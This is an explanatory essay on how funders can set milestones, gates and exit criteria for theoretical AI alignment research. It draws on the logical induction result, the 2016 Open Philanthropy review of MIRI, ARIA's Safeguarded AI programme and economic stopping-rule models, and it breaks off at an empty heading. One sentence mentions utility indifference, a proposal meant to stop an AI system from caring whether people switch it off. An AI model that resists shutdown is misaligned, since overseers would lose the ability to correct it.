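# Milestones and exit criteria for theoretical AI alignment grants

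## What is a milestone in theoretical alignment research, and why is it hard to set one?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, but theoretical researchers work with definitions and proofs. They ask what it would mean for a machine to reason well or to accept correction, and try to state the answer precisely enough to prove things about it. This work may produce nothing testable for years, so funders must decide with little evidence what would count as a reason to continue or stop funding it.

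### An example: logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory does not answer this question. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed a single digit. Someone who has not done the calculation would say about 10%, which seems sensible, but the theory does not allow that answer.

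The solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. The definitions, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give them in short form, run roughly as follows:

- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, …, one for each day. Each list gives the sentences of a formal language prices between 0 and 1, and a share in φ pays $1 if φ is true. Pₙ(φ) = 0.5 means that on day n the reasoner thinks φ as likely as not.
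- A *deductive process* is a computable sequence of growing finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ …, such as the output of a theorem prover.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that turn the day's prices into orders to buy and sell.
- A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all truth assignments consistent with Dₙ on day n, have no upper limit as time passes but do have a lower one.

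A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, where "efficiently" means in time polynomial in n. If the price of φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so prices have to settle. If φ and its negation together cost well under a dollar, a trader could buy both and profit without knowing what φ is about.

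The main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that for any given trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm merges more and more traders into one as the days pass and sets its prices against the merged trader. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed.

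None of this showed that the result would make any AI system safer. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and no one can compute how long that is, so the algorithm's probabilities may still be poor at any given time. The algorithm only assigns probabilities. It does not choose actions or decide which questions to spend computing time on. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they do not intend it for practical use.

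They argue for the relevance of logical induction by analogy. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, is uncomputable, yet its basic method of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Logical induction might also lead to practical methods, and engineers might build more reliable systems if they could relate their shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well. That may be right, but it is a forecast about what engineers will do, which no theorem about traders can establish. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, expresses only cautious optimism that it will help with alignment.

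### The organisations

Garrabrant and his co-authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI says its research from 2013 to 2018 centred on foundational mathematics. The core of that research was *agent foundations*, the study of how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. MIRI's leaders became pessimistic about their research directions in 2020, and the institute now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

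Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has worked on AI safety since 2015 and has helped the couple give over $4 billion. MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from it by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

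The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a US Department of War agency that the government created in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. It reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026. DARPA relies on *programme managers*, who have a fixed term and a budget. They design a research programme, pick its projects and can redirect or end them. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they set the milestones themselves and typically stay less than five years.

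Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body with unusual freedom in how it distributes money. ARIA says the government allocated it at least £1 billion in June 2025. It calls its programme managers Programme Directors. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop *formal verification*, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification.

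### What a funder can stop, and when

Much of this depends on the type of grant. *General support* goes to an organisation to spend as it judges best, so the funder cannot end one line of research and keep another. It can only decline to renew when the grant runs out. Open Philanthropy's 2016 general support grant to MIRI, for example, was $500,000 for one year, and MIRI put its budget that year at about $1.75 million. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered general support as well as research funding, typically for one or two years.

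A *project grant* pays for a named piece of work. The logical induction research had one from a 2015 funding programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. A funder can decline to renew a project grant without affecting the rest of the organisation's funding, and if it pays in instalments, it can withhold one where the agreement allows. The drawback for theory is that the money is tied to the question in the proposal, and the researchers may have found a better question by the second year.

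Under a *staged contract*, the funder commits to one phase at a time. It can stop at the end of any phase without breaking a promise, and the contract may also let it stop sooner.

A **milestone** is a result or event, named in advance with a date, that someone uses to check progress. In 2015, MIRI set itself the milestone of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on; a naturalized version would be part of that world. The target has a name and a date but no test, since MIRI named no theorem whose proof would show that an agent was fully naturalized. A year later, MIRI could say only that logical induction looked like a promising step.

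A **gate**, or go/no-go decision, is a scheduled point at which the funder decides whether to pay for the next stage. The boundary between two phases of Safeguarded AI's applications work served as one. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency let every first-phase project run to its scheduled end but dropped the planned call for the second phase.

An **exit criterion** is a condition, stated in advance, under which funding ends. It is *result-based* if funding ends because the work fails to deliver what the parties agreed. Open Philanthropy came close to setting one in 2016, when it said it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's support in two to three years' time without a stronger case for the value of the research. An exit criterion is *premise-based* if funding ends because an assumption about the world turns out to be false, however well the work goes. ARIA dropped its second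 phase for this kind of reason. Its plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both harmless and harmful ends, might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress in AI had falsified it. The research teams had not failed, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. To make this an exit criterion, a funder would state in the original plan both the hypothesis and what would refute it.

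### Why theory resists milestones

Milestones in theoretical alignment research are hard to set because researchers may not know in advance what would count as a solution, whereas an engineer who promises a lighter battery knows what "lighter" means. On logical uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", so researchers had listed 17 properties they wanted and looked for conflicts between them. They found some. One property, which Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, requires that a reasoner's belief in a universal statement approach certainty as it sees more and more of the examples. No computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can have this property. A funder who required all 17 would have seemed careful but would have set a milestone that no one could meet.

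The criterion that worked was itself part of the discovery. Since the 1960s, philosophers had called for a weaker version of the rule that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Nobody found a version from which so much else followed until 2016, when one was defined using polynomial-time traders. However, MIRI had posed a relevant open problem about six months before the announcement. It had one simple algorithm that picked up logical relationships between claims and another that picked up statistical regularities, such as those in the digits of π, but the two seemed incompatible. "Find a single method that does both" would have been a good milestone in the spring of 2016. It is much harder to see how anyone could have written that milestone in 2013, when MIRI turned to full-time technical research.

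A quiet year is difficult to interpret as well. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, responded to the outside experts who had assessed MIRI's papers for its funder. He agreed that neither of the two papers behind those algorithms was particularly compelling on its own. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction. But a failing programme can also produce two modest papers, and a reviewer that summer had no sure way to tell the difference. Soares attributed the difficulty to mathematical intuitions about which loose ends to pursue, which he found very hard to convey to others. Yudkowsky added, in comments that Soares appended, that the most useful ideas would have simple cores, so a reviewer would think he could have come up with them himself.

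The problem with this defence is that a funder has no grounds to stop a programme if neither expert opinion nor a lack of results can count against it. A commenter on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post doubted that even specialists would need long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its work, and said that the usual signs of good research, such as academic endorsement, were thin. Soares did say that the work should become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to.

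A clean proof is direct evidence of progress, but a funder also needs to know how relevant the research is to reducing the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy asked these two questions separately about MIRI's work. Researchers can fully meet a milestone such as "prove X by June" while working on something the funder should stop supporting.

The opposite mistake is to treat a disproof as a failure to deliver. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences that had many attractive properties. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computable method can approximate it, and that Gaifman's property conflicts with computability even if the reasoner only has to meet a very weak consistency requirement, so long as it avoids unfounded certainty. Later researchers then knew which property to give up. Yudkowsky considered Stuart Armstrong's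 first proposal for "utility indifference", a scheme meant to make an AI system indifferent to whether people switch it off, a large conceptual advance even though it did not work at all. Sawin and Demski's result is stronger evidence of progress because anyone competent can check the proof, whereas the worth of Armstrong's failed proposal is a matter of judgement. A funder who accepted every failure as an advance could never conclude that a grantee had missed a milestone.

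By its review date, then, a theory project can have reached any of four outcomes:

- **Proved.** The researchers have established the statement they set out to prove, or built the object they set out to build.
- **Refuted.** They, or someone else, have shown that the statement is false or that no such object can exist.
- **Restated.** They have found the question badly posed and replaced it with a more precise one, which remains open.
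- **No result.** The question stands where it stood. Garrabrant and colleagues reported this for one item on their list, sensible answers to questions about what would follow if a true theorem were false. They had intuitive reasons to expect good behaviour from their algorithm there, and no guarantee.

If only a proof counts as meeting a milestone, the other three outcomes all receive the same score. The result also depends on the review date. A review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty would have found a restatement of the problem in April 2016 and a proved theorem that September.

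## When is stopping worth more than continuing?

At a review date, a funder must weigh the cost of further work against its possible benefits. This is easiest when only two of the four outcomes can occur, a proof or no result, and everyone recognises success as soon as it happens. Economists have solved that case exactly. Theory grants differ from it in several ways, some of which favour stopping earlier and others later.

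### The basic stopping rule

A line of work is *sound* if it can succeed. The funder initially believes the work is sound with probability p₀. Sound work succeeds at a constant rate of L per year, so the average wait is 1/L years. The work costs c per year until it succeeds, and success is worth V.

After t years, sound work has a chance of e^(−Lt) of having produced nothing, while unsound work has certainly produced nothing. By Bayes' rule, a funder who has seen no success should then believe that the work is sound with probability

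p(t) = p₀·e^(−Lt) / (p₀·e^(−Lt) + 1 − p₀).

Over the next short stretch of time, dt, the funder pays c·dt for a chance p·L·dt of gaining V. Continuing is worthwhile while p·L·V exceeds c, so the funder should stop when the belief falls to

p* = c / (L·V).

Here the funder can correctly decide when to stop by looking only one day ahead. That approach usually undervalues research, because today's work may turn up something that makes tomorrow's more attractive. In this case, though, the only possible good news is success itself, which V already counts in full, and every day without success lowers the belief. Once a day's work is not worth its cost, no later day's work will be either, and before that point the funder has no reason to withhold money. The funder's patience does not change the best stopping date; *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) notes that the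 discount rate does not appear in its formula for that date. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) reaches the same threshold for a research project that needs a constant flow of money, and lists research foundations deciding on renewals among its intended applications.

If p₀ = 0.2, L = 0.25, V = $100 million and c = $2 million, the threshold is 2/(0.25 × 100) = 0.08. The odds that the work is sound start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and reach the threshold when they fall to 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. They shrink by a factor of e^(−0.25t), so this takes t = ln(0.25/0.087)/0.25, or about 4.2 years.

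If a funder started 100 such lines of work and 20 were sound, about 13 would have succeeded by the stopping date. The funder would then end the remaining 87, of which about 7 (8%, the threshold) would be sound. Those 7 are *false stops*, lines of work that would have succeeded with continued funding. The best possible rule still abandons about a third of the sound work, because finding the rest would cost more than it is worth. A funder who wants no false stops will have to accept a lot of *false continuation*, which is funding work that will not succeed.

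At the outset, each line of work is worth about $5.2 million to a funder who stops on time. Missing the date by a year or so costs little. Stopping after three years would leave $4.9 million, and stopping after six would leave $4.7 million. A ten-year commitment would leave only $0.9 million. If the funder has the four numbers roughly right, setting a stopping date matters more than choosing exactly the right one.

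### Adding a deadline

A theorem about alignment helps only if people can use it before it is too late. Suppose engineers would need five years to put a result to use, and the hazard rate of an event that would make it useless, such as the arrival of dangerous AI systems, is 15% per year. The chance that the result will still be useful after five years is e^(−0.15 × 5), or 47%, so V falls from $100 million to about $47 million.

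The threshold rises to 2/(0.25 × 47) = 0.17, and the funder should stop after about ten months instead of 4.2 years. The work is hardly worth starting, since its value at the outset falls from $5.2 million to about $0.14 million. This is why a grant might have a premise-based exit criterion. A funder who raises its estimate of the hazard may have to stop at once, even though nothing about the research has changed. Timing was also a factor in MIRI's decision about its own research programmes.

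The stopping date depends heavily on the hazard. At 5% a year the funder should stop after 3.1 years, at 10% after two years, and above about 18% it should not start. Shortening the path to use helps nearly as much as lowering the hazard. If engineers needed two years instead of five, the 15% hazard would allow 2.9 years of work.

These figures assume that the hazard is constant from year to year. In that case, the risk that the event arrives during the research lowers the project's value but does not change how confident the funder must be to continue. If the hazard is rising, V falls as the work goes on and the funder should stop sooner. A fixed cut-off makes the rule stricter still. If results were useless after year eight and took five years to apply, the funder could not justify paying for the work beyond year three, however confident they were in it.

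### How sensitive is the date to L and V?

A funder knows c and can at least argue about p₀, but nobody can measure L, the rate at which sound theory succeeds, or V, which in alignment is the value of a reduction in risk times the chance that a theorem brings it about. The table gives the number of years after which a funder should stop, with p₀ held at 0.2 and c at $2 million.

| L (per year) | V = $50m | V = $100m | V = $200m | V = $1bn |
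|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | do not start | 0 (break-even) | 8.1 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Reasonable people could defend any of these columns, yet their recommendations range from not starting to paying for 25 years. A higher V always makes the stopping date later. A higher L can move it either way, as Halac and colleagues show. Faster work is worth more per year, but a year without success is also stronger evidence that the work is unsound. With V at $100 million, the two effects balance when L is about a quarter, so 4.2 years is the longest that any value of L would justify. A funder who is confident about V but has no idea about L can therefore set an upper limit on how long to fund the work.

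A little evidence on L comes from mathematics. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them. The share still open fell exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to an L of about 0.006. At that rate, the work in the example would be worth starting only if success were worth at least about $1.7 billion. But famous conjectures may be famous because they are hard, as Bergal notes, and people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Alignment theorists can also choose and rewrite their questions, which nobody can do with a famous conjecture. Their L should therefore be higher, though the data do not show by how much.

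Past rates are also becoming a worse guide. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, and the model solved it with a different approach from theirs. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Someone had already stated all of these questions precisely, so the results are weaker evidence about how quickly AI will find the right definitions, which is often the hard part of alignment theory.

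If L can rise, stopping need not be final. Suppose a funder stops the example project at a belief of 8%, and new tools then double L to 0.5. The threshold halves to 4%, so the project is worth funding for another year and a half. A funder who expects such a rise may do better to wait for it, if there is no deadline. The stopping rule is then no longer exact, because waiting itself has value.

The formula is therefore more useful in reverse, to work out what a funder would have to believe to keep paying. With a prior of 20% and L at 0.25, the funder's belief falls to 2% after ten years without success, so an eleventh year makes sense only if success is worth at least about $400 million. People can discuss that claim, and the funder can write it down before the first payment.

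### What belongs in V?

People disagree about V partly because they count different things. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) studies a decision-maker who divides effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that either never pays or pays lump sums at random times. "Exponential" refers to the waiting time until the first payment, and "bandit" to a slot machine. The decision-maker's belief that the risky option pays falls as in the basic rule until the first payment, when it jumps to certainty.

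Someone who compared only the immediate returns would give up the risky option too early, because the first success also shows that more will follow. The cut-off equals c/(L·V) once V includes those later gains. For example, if a theorem is worth $50 million in itself and opens up further work worth another $50 million, a funder who counts only the theorem will stop after 1.1 years instead of 4.2.

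Keller and colleagues mainly studied several decision-makers who watch one another's results. Each would prefer that the others do the exploring. In the only equilibrium where they all behave alike, they stop at the same belief as someone working alone, although the group would gain from continuing longer. In grant terms, two funders who each value a result at $50 million would both stop once the belief fell to 16%, but acting together they would continue down to 8%. A philanthropic funder that counts benefits to everyone avoids much of this problem, though it still has to resist assuming that somebody else will pay.

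Two of their assumptions fit theoretical research badly: that everyone sees a breakthrough when it happens, as when an oil company strikes oil, and that a single breakthrough settles the question for good. The logical induction theorem, for example, did not settle whether agent foundations was sound.

### What is a gate worth?

Under the basic rule, the funder learns only by waiting. A gate lets the funder learn from a smaller piece of work before paying for the rest. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes milestones in venture capital as a way to learn about a project's quality at a reduced cost, while the investor can still pull out. The value of being able to act on later information is called *option value*.

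Suppose a pilot costs $1 million, the full project costs $8 million more, and the project returns $40 million if the work is sound and nothing otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that the work is sound, funding everything at the start loses $1 million on average (0.2 × 40 − 9 = −1). Now suppose the funder adds a gate after the pilot that passes 80% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. There is then a 40% chance that the project continues, including a 16% chance that it continues and is sound. The gate turns the expected loss into an expected gain of $2.2 million (0.16 × 40 − 0.4 × 8 − 1 = 2.2).

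With a prior of 40%, paying for everything is already worth $7 million, and the gate adds less. The table shows both cases and a worse gate that passes only 60% of sound work.

| Prior | No gate | Gate: 80% of sound work passes | Gate: 60% of sound work passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1.0m | $2.2m | $0.9m |
| 40% | $7.0m | $7.8m | $5.2m |

At the 40% prior, the worse gate loses $1.8 million of value. A false stop forgoes $40 million to save $8 million, a net loss of $32 million, while a false continuation wastes $8 million. Wrongly stopping one sound project cancels out the savings from stopping four unsound ones. At this prior, the gate is worth having only if at least about 74% of sound work passes it.

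A funder who has promised to stop after any failed gate can lose a lot. A failure at the worse gate lowers the chance that the work is sound from 40% to about 28%, but the remaining $8 million is worth spending at any chance above 8/40, or 20%, so the funder should continue. A failure at the better gate lowers the chance to 16%, so the funder should stop. Running the test loses the funder nothing if they stop only when the updated chance falls below the break-even point.

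This is a serious worry for theory, because reviewers may well miss sound work, as MIRI's could have done in 2016. No one has measured what share of sound theory passes such a review, and at the 40% prior, whether the gate helps or harms depends on that share. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the gate on how researchers work, which is covered by separate models and experiments on tolerance of failure.

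### When good news arrives gradually

In the basic rule, the belief can only fall until success arrives. But much research gives encouraging signs along the way, and then it can make sense to pay for work whose expected return is below its cost. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyses projects of this kind that pass through a fixed series of stages. The funder pays for each stage as it comes, may stop at any point, and receives a benefit only when the last stage is complete. Each stage moves the estimate of the final benefit up or down and makes it less uncertain.

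Let μ be the current estimate of the benefit, σ its standard deviation and C the expected cost of finishing. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work advances, and that the funder can review the project continuously. The funder should then continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

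The right-hand side is the average of a bell curve centred on zero, counting only the part above μ. It grows with σ, so greater uncertainty justifies more patience. If $8 million of cost remains and σ is also $8 million, the funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above about $2.4 million. A funder who had to decide now, with no chance to stop later, would require $8 million. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, it can be right to continue even if the expected benefit is negative. The funder will never receive a negative benefit, because it will stop first if the news stays bad. Roberts and Weitzman note that a cheap seismic test may be worth running on an oil field that looks unprofitable.

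This rule can be much more lenient than the basic rule, c/(L·V). Under the basic rule, MIRI's two modest papers before logical induction count as no result, and the funder grows steadily more pessimistic. Roberts and Weitzman would have the funder revise μ after each paper. The funder should therefore be more patient than the basic rule allows, provided reviewers can tell whether a partial result is promising. Otherwise the funder learns nothing useful from the papers, and there is no option value to pay for. This makes Soares's defence of MIRI awkward, because if outsiders cannot see the progress, they lose the best reason to keep paying while they wait.

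Roberts and Weitzman's assumptions are hard for theoretical research to meet. The funder has to know the stages and their order, which nobody knew for logical induction, and how much uncertainty each stage will remove. They also exclude sudden breakthroughs, which they leave for others to study. One of their conclusions holds without many of these assumptions. When the order of work is open, the stages that yield the most information per dollar should come first. In theoretical research, that might mean trying to refute the central assumption before building on it.

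### When only the researcher can see progress

The analysis so far assumes that the funder sees everything the researcher sees. Often the funder sees less, and the researcher has their own reasons to want the money to continue. In Bergemann and Hege's model, the researcher controls the funds and can spend them on something else. The investor therefore has to leave the researcher a large enough share of any success to make honest work attractive, and when the chance of success is low, the expected proceeds are too small to satisfy both of them. Where the investor can see how the researcher uses the money, funding slows down and ends for good by the time the belief in success falls to twice the efficient threshold. In the example, that means 16% instead of 8%, a point that fully funded work reaches after 1.1 years. A charitable funder does not need a share of the proceeds, so the exact figure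 does not carry over, but the concern about control does, since a researcher may prefer a pet question to the one the funder is paying for.

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, consider a project that needs two breakthroughs in a row, the first visible only to the researcher and the second visible to everyone. A single deadline works badly because a researcher who nears it without the first breakthrough has almost no chance of finishing and stops trying. A firm rule that ends the project unless there is progress by a certain date is no better, because it encourages researchers to claim progress they haven't made.

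Their best contract has a *soft deadline*. The funder guarantees support until that date, then asks for a progress report. If the researcher reports the first breakthrough, they get a fixed and fairly short time to finish. Otherwise, the project goes on probation, and the funder may cancel it at random, at a constant rate, until progress comes. The time allowed after a reported breakthrough is too short for a researcher to gain by lying. Hiding a real breakthrough is also a mistake, because it exposes the project to cancellation.

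Green and Taylor's formulas put the soft deadline at about 9.5 years if each breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.25 a year, V stays at $100 million and c at $2 million a year, and misdirected money is worth as much to the researcher as it costs the funder. A "yes" then gives the researcher another 5.1 years, and a "no" brings a cancellation risk of roughly 20% a year. These periods are long because Green and Taylor assume that everyone knows the project is sound. The deadline exists only to discourage misuse of the money, and the funder would never stop if it could trust the researcher. In the basic rule, the funder stops because it has lost confidence in the work. A theory funder faces both possible misuse and doubts about the work, so it cannot take its dates from Green and Taylor alone.

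The contract also depends on conditions that grants lack. The researcher is rewarded only if the project succeeds, whereas a theorist on a grant draws a salary either way. The funder must also be willing to decide at random whether to cancel. In a related model, Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor who cannot commit to doing this gives the contractor more time, as any real foundation probably would.

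Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, comes closer to describing a theory grant, because neither side knows at the start whether the project is good. The researcher may privately make a finding that shows it is. If pay fell after good news, as a funder might like, the researcher would keep the finding quiet. Li proves that the funder can do no better than to fix a schedule of success bonuses in advance, with amounts that depend on the date and not on the researcher's reports. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then drop to a level at which only someone who has made a finding would continue. Researchers without one quit on their own, so the funder does not have to judge their claims. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a project but generally sets the yearly amounts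 when it makes the award. The result depends on success that both sides can verify and write into a contract.

Success is easier to verify for a stated theorem than for a research agenda. A funder could offer a bonus for proving a specific conjecture and use a proof checker to determine whether the researcher had earned it.

### When success is hard to recognise

All these models work only if someone can tell when the project has succeeded. In alignment theory, people can check a proof within weeks and still disagree years later about whether it matters. This makes both successes and failures weaker evidence.

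If sound work produces an impressive theorem at a rate of 0.25 a year and unsound work at a rate of 0.15, a theorem raises a 20% belief that the work is sound to only 29%. A lack of theorems is weak evidence too. After 4.2 years without one, the 20% belief falls to 14%, compared with 8% under the basic rule. *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* (Keller and Rady) studies this kind of problem, in which the risky option produces successes at either a high or a low rate and no single success proves which. The number of theorems is therefore a poor exit criterion for a funder unless reviewers can distinguish the theorems that sound work would produce from those that any competent group would.

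Suppose that unsound work eventually ends in a refutation such as Sawin and Demski's, and that these refutations arrive at the same rate as proofs from sound work. A period with neither is then no evidence about whether the work is sound. The belief therefore stays at 20%, and in the example the funder should keep paying until one or the other arrives. The 4.2-year date applies to work that can fail only by never finishing. A funder that can get researchers to pose questions with a possible negative answer will learn more from its grants and can reasonably wait longer.

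Theoretical work may also need several steps before it can succeed. With two steps to complete, the chance of finishing in the first few days is practically zero, so a funder who applied p·L·V < c literally would never begin. The rule has to account for the whole sequence of steps, as Roberts and Weitzman's does, even though the sequence is usually unknown in theoretical work.

Finally, suppose that a success in the original example becomes apparent only two years after it happens, and that the funder cannot pause the work while waiting. The best time to stop moves only slightly, from 4.2 years to about 4.0. But at that point there is an 8% chance that the work is sound but unfinished, and a further 5% chance that it has already succeeded without anyone noticing. The funder should therefore stop paying for new work but keep reading the old papers for at least two more years.

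## What conditions did Open Philanthropy set on its support for MIRI, and did they bind?

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI, worth $14.6 million in total. Before the first grant, it reviewed MIRI's research unusually thoroughly and was unconvinced. It made the grant anyway and wrote down what it would probably need to see before renewing its support in the longer run. By 2020 its yearly support had grown nearly ninefold, but it did not say in any of its later grant announcements that MIRI had met those conditions.

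### The 2016 review

Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. MIRI sent him four papers and one unpublished result, which it considered its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months. The unpublished result was logical induction, and two of the papers, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, had led to it. The other two were *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft about approximation algorithms, and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, about how a theorem-proving system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards newer staff, because a large grant would pay for new hires and it wanted to know what one more would contribute.

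Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student supplied outside reviews. Logical induction had no outside reviewer because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it after a presentation instead. Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safer AI. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

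The advisers judged the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on reflection, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers' discussion left Open Philanthropy with the impression that all the work under review was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They expected a supervised student to do much better. This comparison became the best-known line of the review, but it is harsher than the evidence supports, because the review covered a selection of papers that favoured new staff. By Soares's count, MIRI put out ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

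The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement could have become a premise-based exit criterion, since a funder can track how fast deep learning advances without reading MIRI's proofs. Open Philanthropy did not make it one, and its later grant announcements do not mention the judgement again.

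Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares's reply quotes them at length. One adviser objected that the long-run guarantees in *Inductive Coherence* concern how powerful a reasoner is, not how safe, since a system that misses a pattern may be perfectly safe if it stays suitably uncertain. The adviser would rather have seen work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the value of its options. Soares answered that the machine learning community was well placed to do that kind of research without MIRI.

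He traced the dispute to disagreement about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first. A new theorem about logical uncertainty would not answer either question.

### What could the reviews have shown?

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews and to say which results a funder should treat as informative. Soares replied with probabilities. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what happened.

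| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressive, and one reviewer found gaps in the main proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with these forecasts, which Soares had made with low confidence. The gaps in the proof came closest to a surprise, because Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect. The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI published clarifications.

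Open Philanthropy understood MIRI to predict that, whether or not the progress was real, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If so, a negative review is very weak evidence, much weaker than a positive one. Suppose Soares's 20% is the chance that a reviewer would call *Inductive Coherence* good if MIRI were making real progress, and that a similar paper from a dead-end programme would get the same praise 10% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer then lowers a 50% belief in real progress only to 47%, and four, if their verdicts were independent, would lower it to 38%. One impressed reviewer raises it to 67%.

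The forecast mostly came true, but this does not support MIRI's case either, because the head of a failing programme who knew how outsiders saw it would have made the same forecast.

Soares expected a better reception from the advisers, who would rate the papers as progress on MIRI's own agenda, than from the outside reviewers. For *Inductive Coherence*, he put the chance of a "good" rating at 45% and a "bad" one at 15%. He also thought it 70% likely that Christiano would see the two papers on logical uncertainty together as legitimate progress. Christiano did tend to be the most optimistic adviser, but the funder concluded overall that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda. Because MIRI had expected a better reception from the advisers, their doubts should count for more than the professors' doubts.

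The two sides had also misunderstood each other about what the reviews could show. In comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that he had meant to warn Beckstead that the papers themselves revealed little about MIRI's technical output. Open Philanthropy took him to mean that only the outside reviews would reveal little, and that its advisers' reviews would still be informative. MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave the advisers' reviews considerable weight, and Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction. Soares would have sent different papers to show technical strength. One of these was on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, and he had put its chance of a good outside review at over 40%, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not fit other selection criteria.

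Beckstead had invited MIRI to propose a better exercise if it thought this one was a waste of time. Soares published a reply that contained forecasts but no alternative test, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. They went ahead with the test without agreeing on what a failure would mean, even though MIRI had said it would probably fail.

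### Why $500,000?

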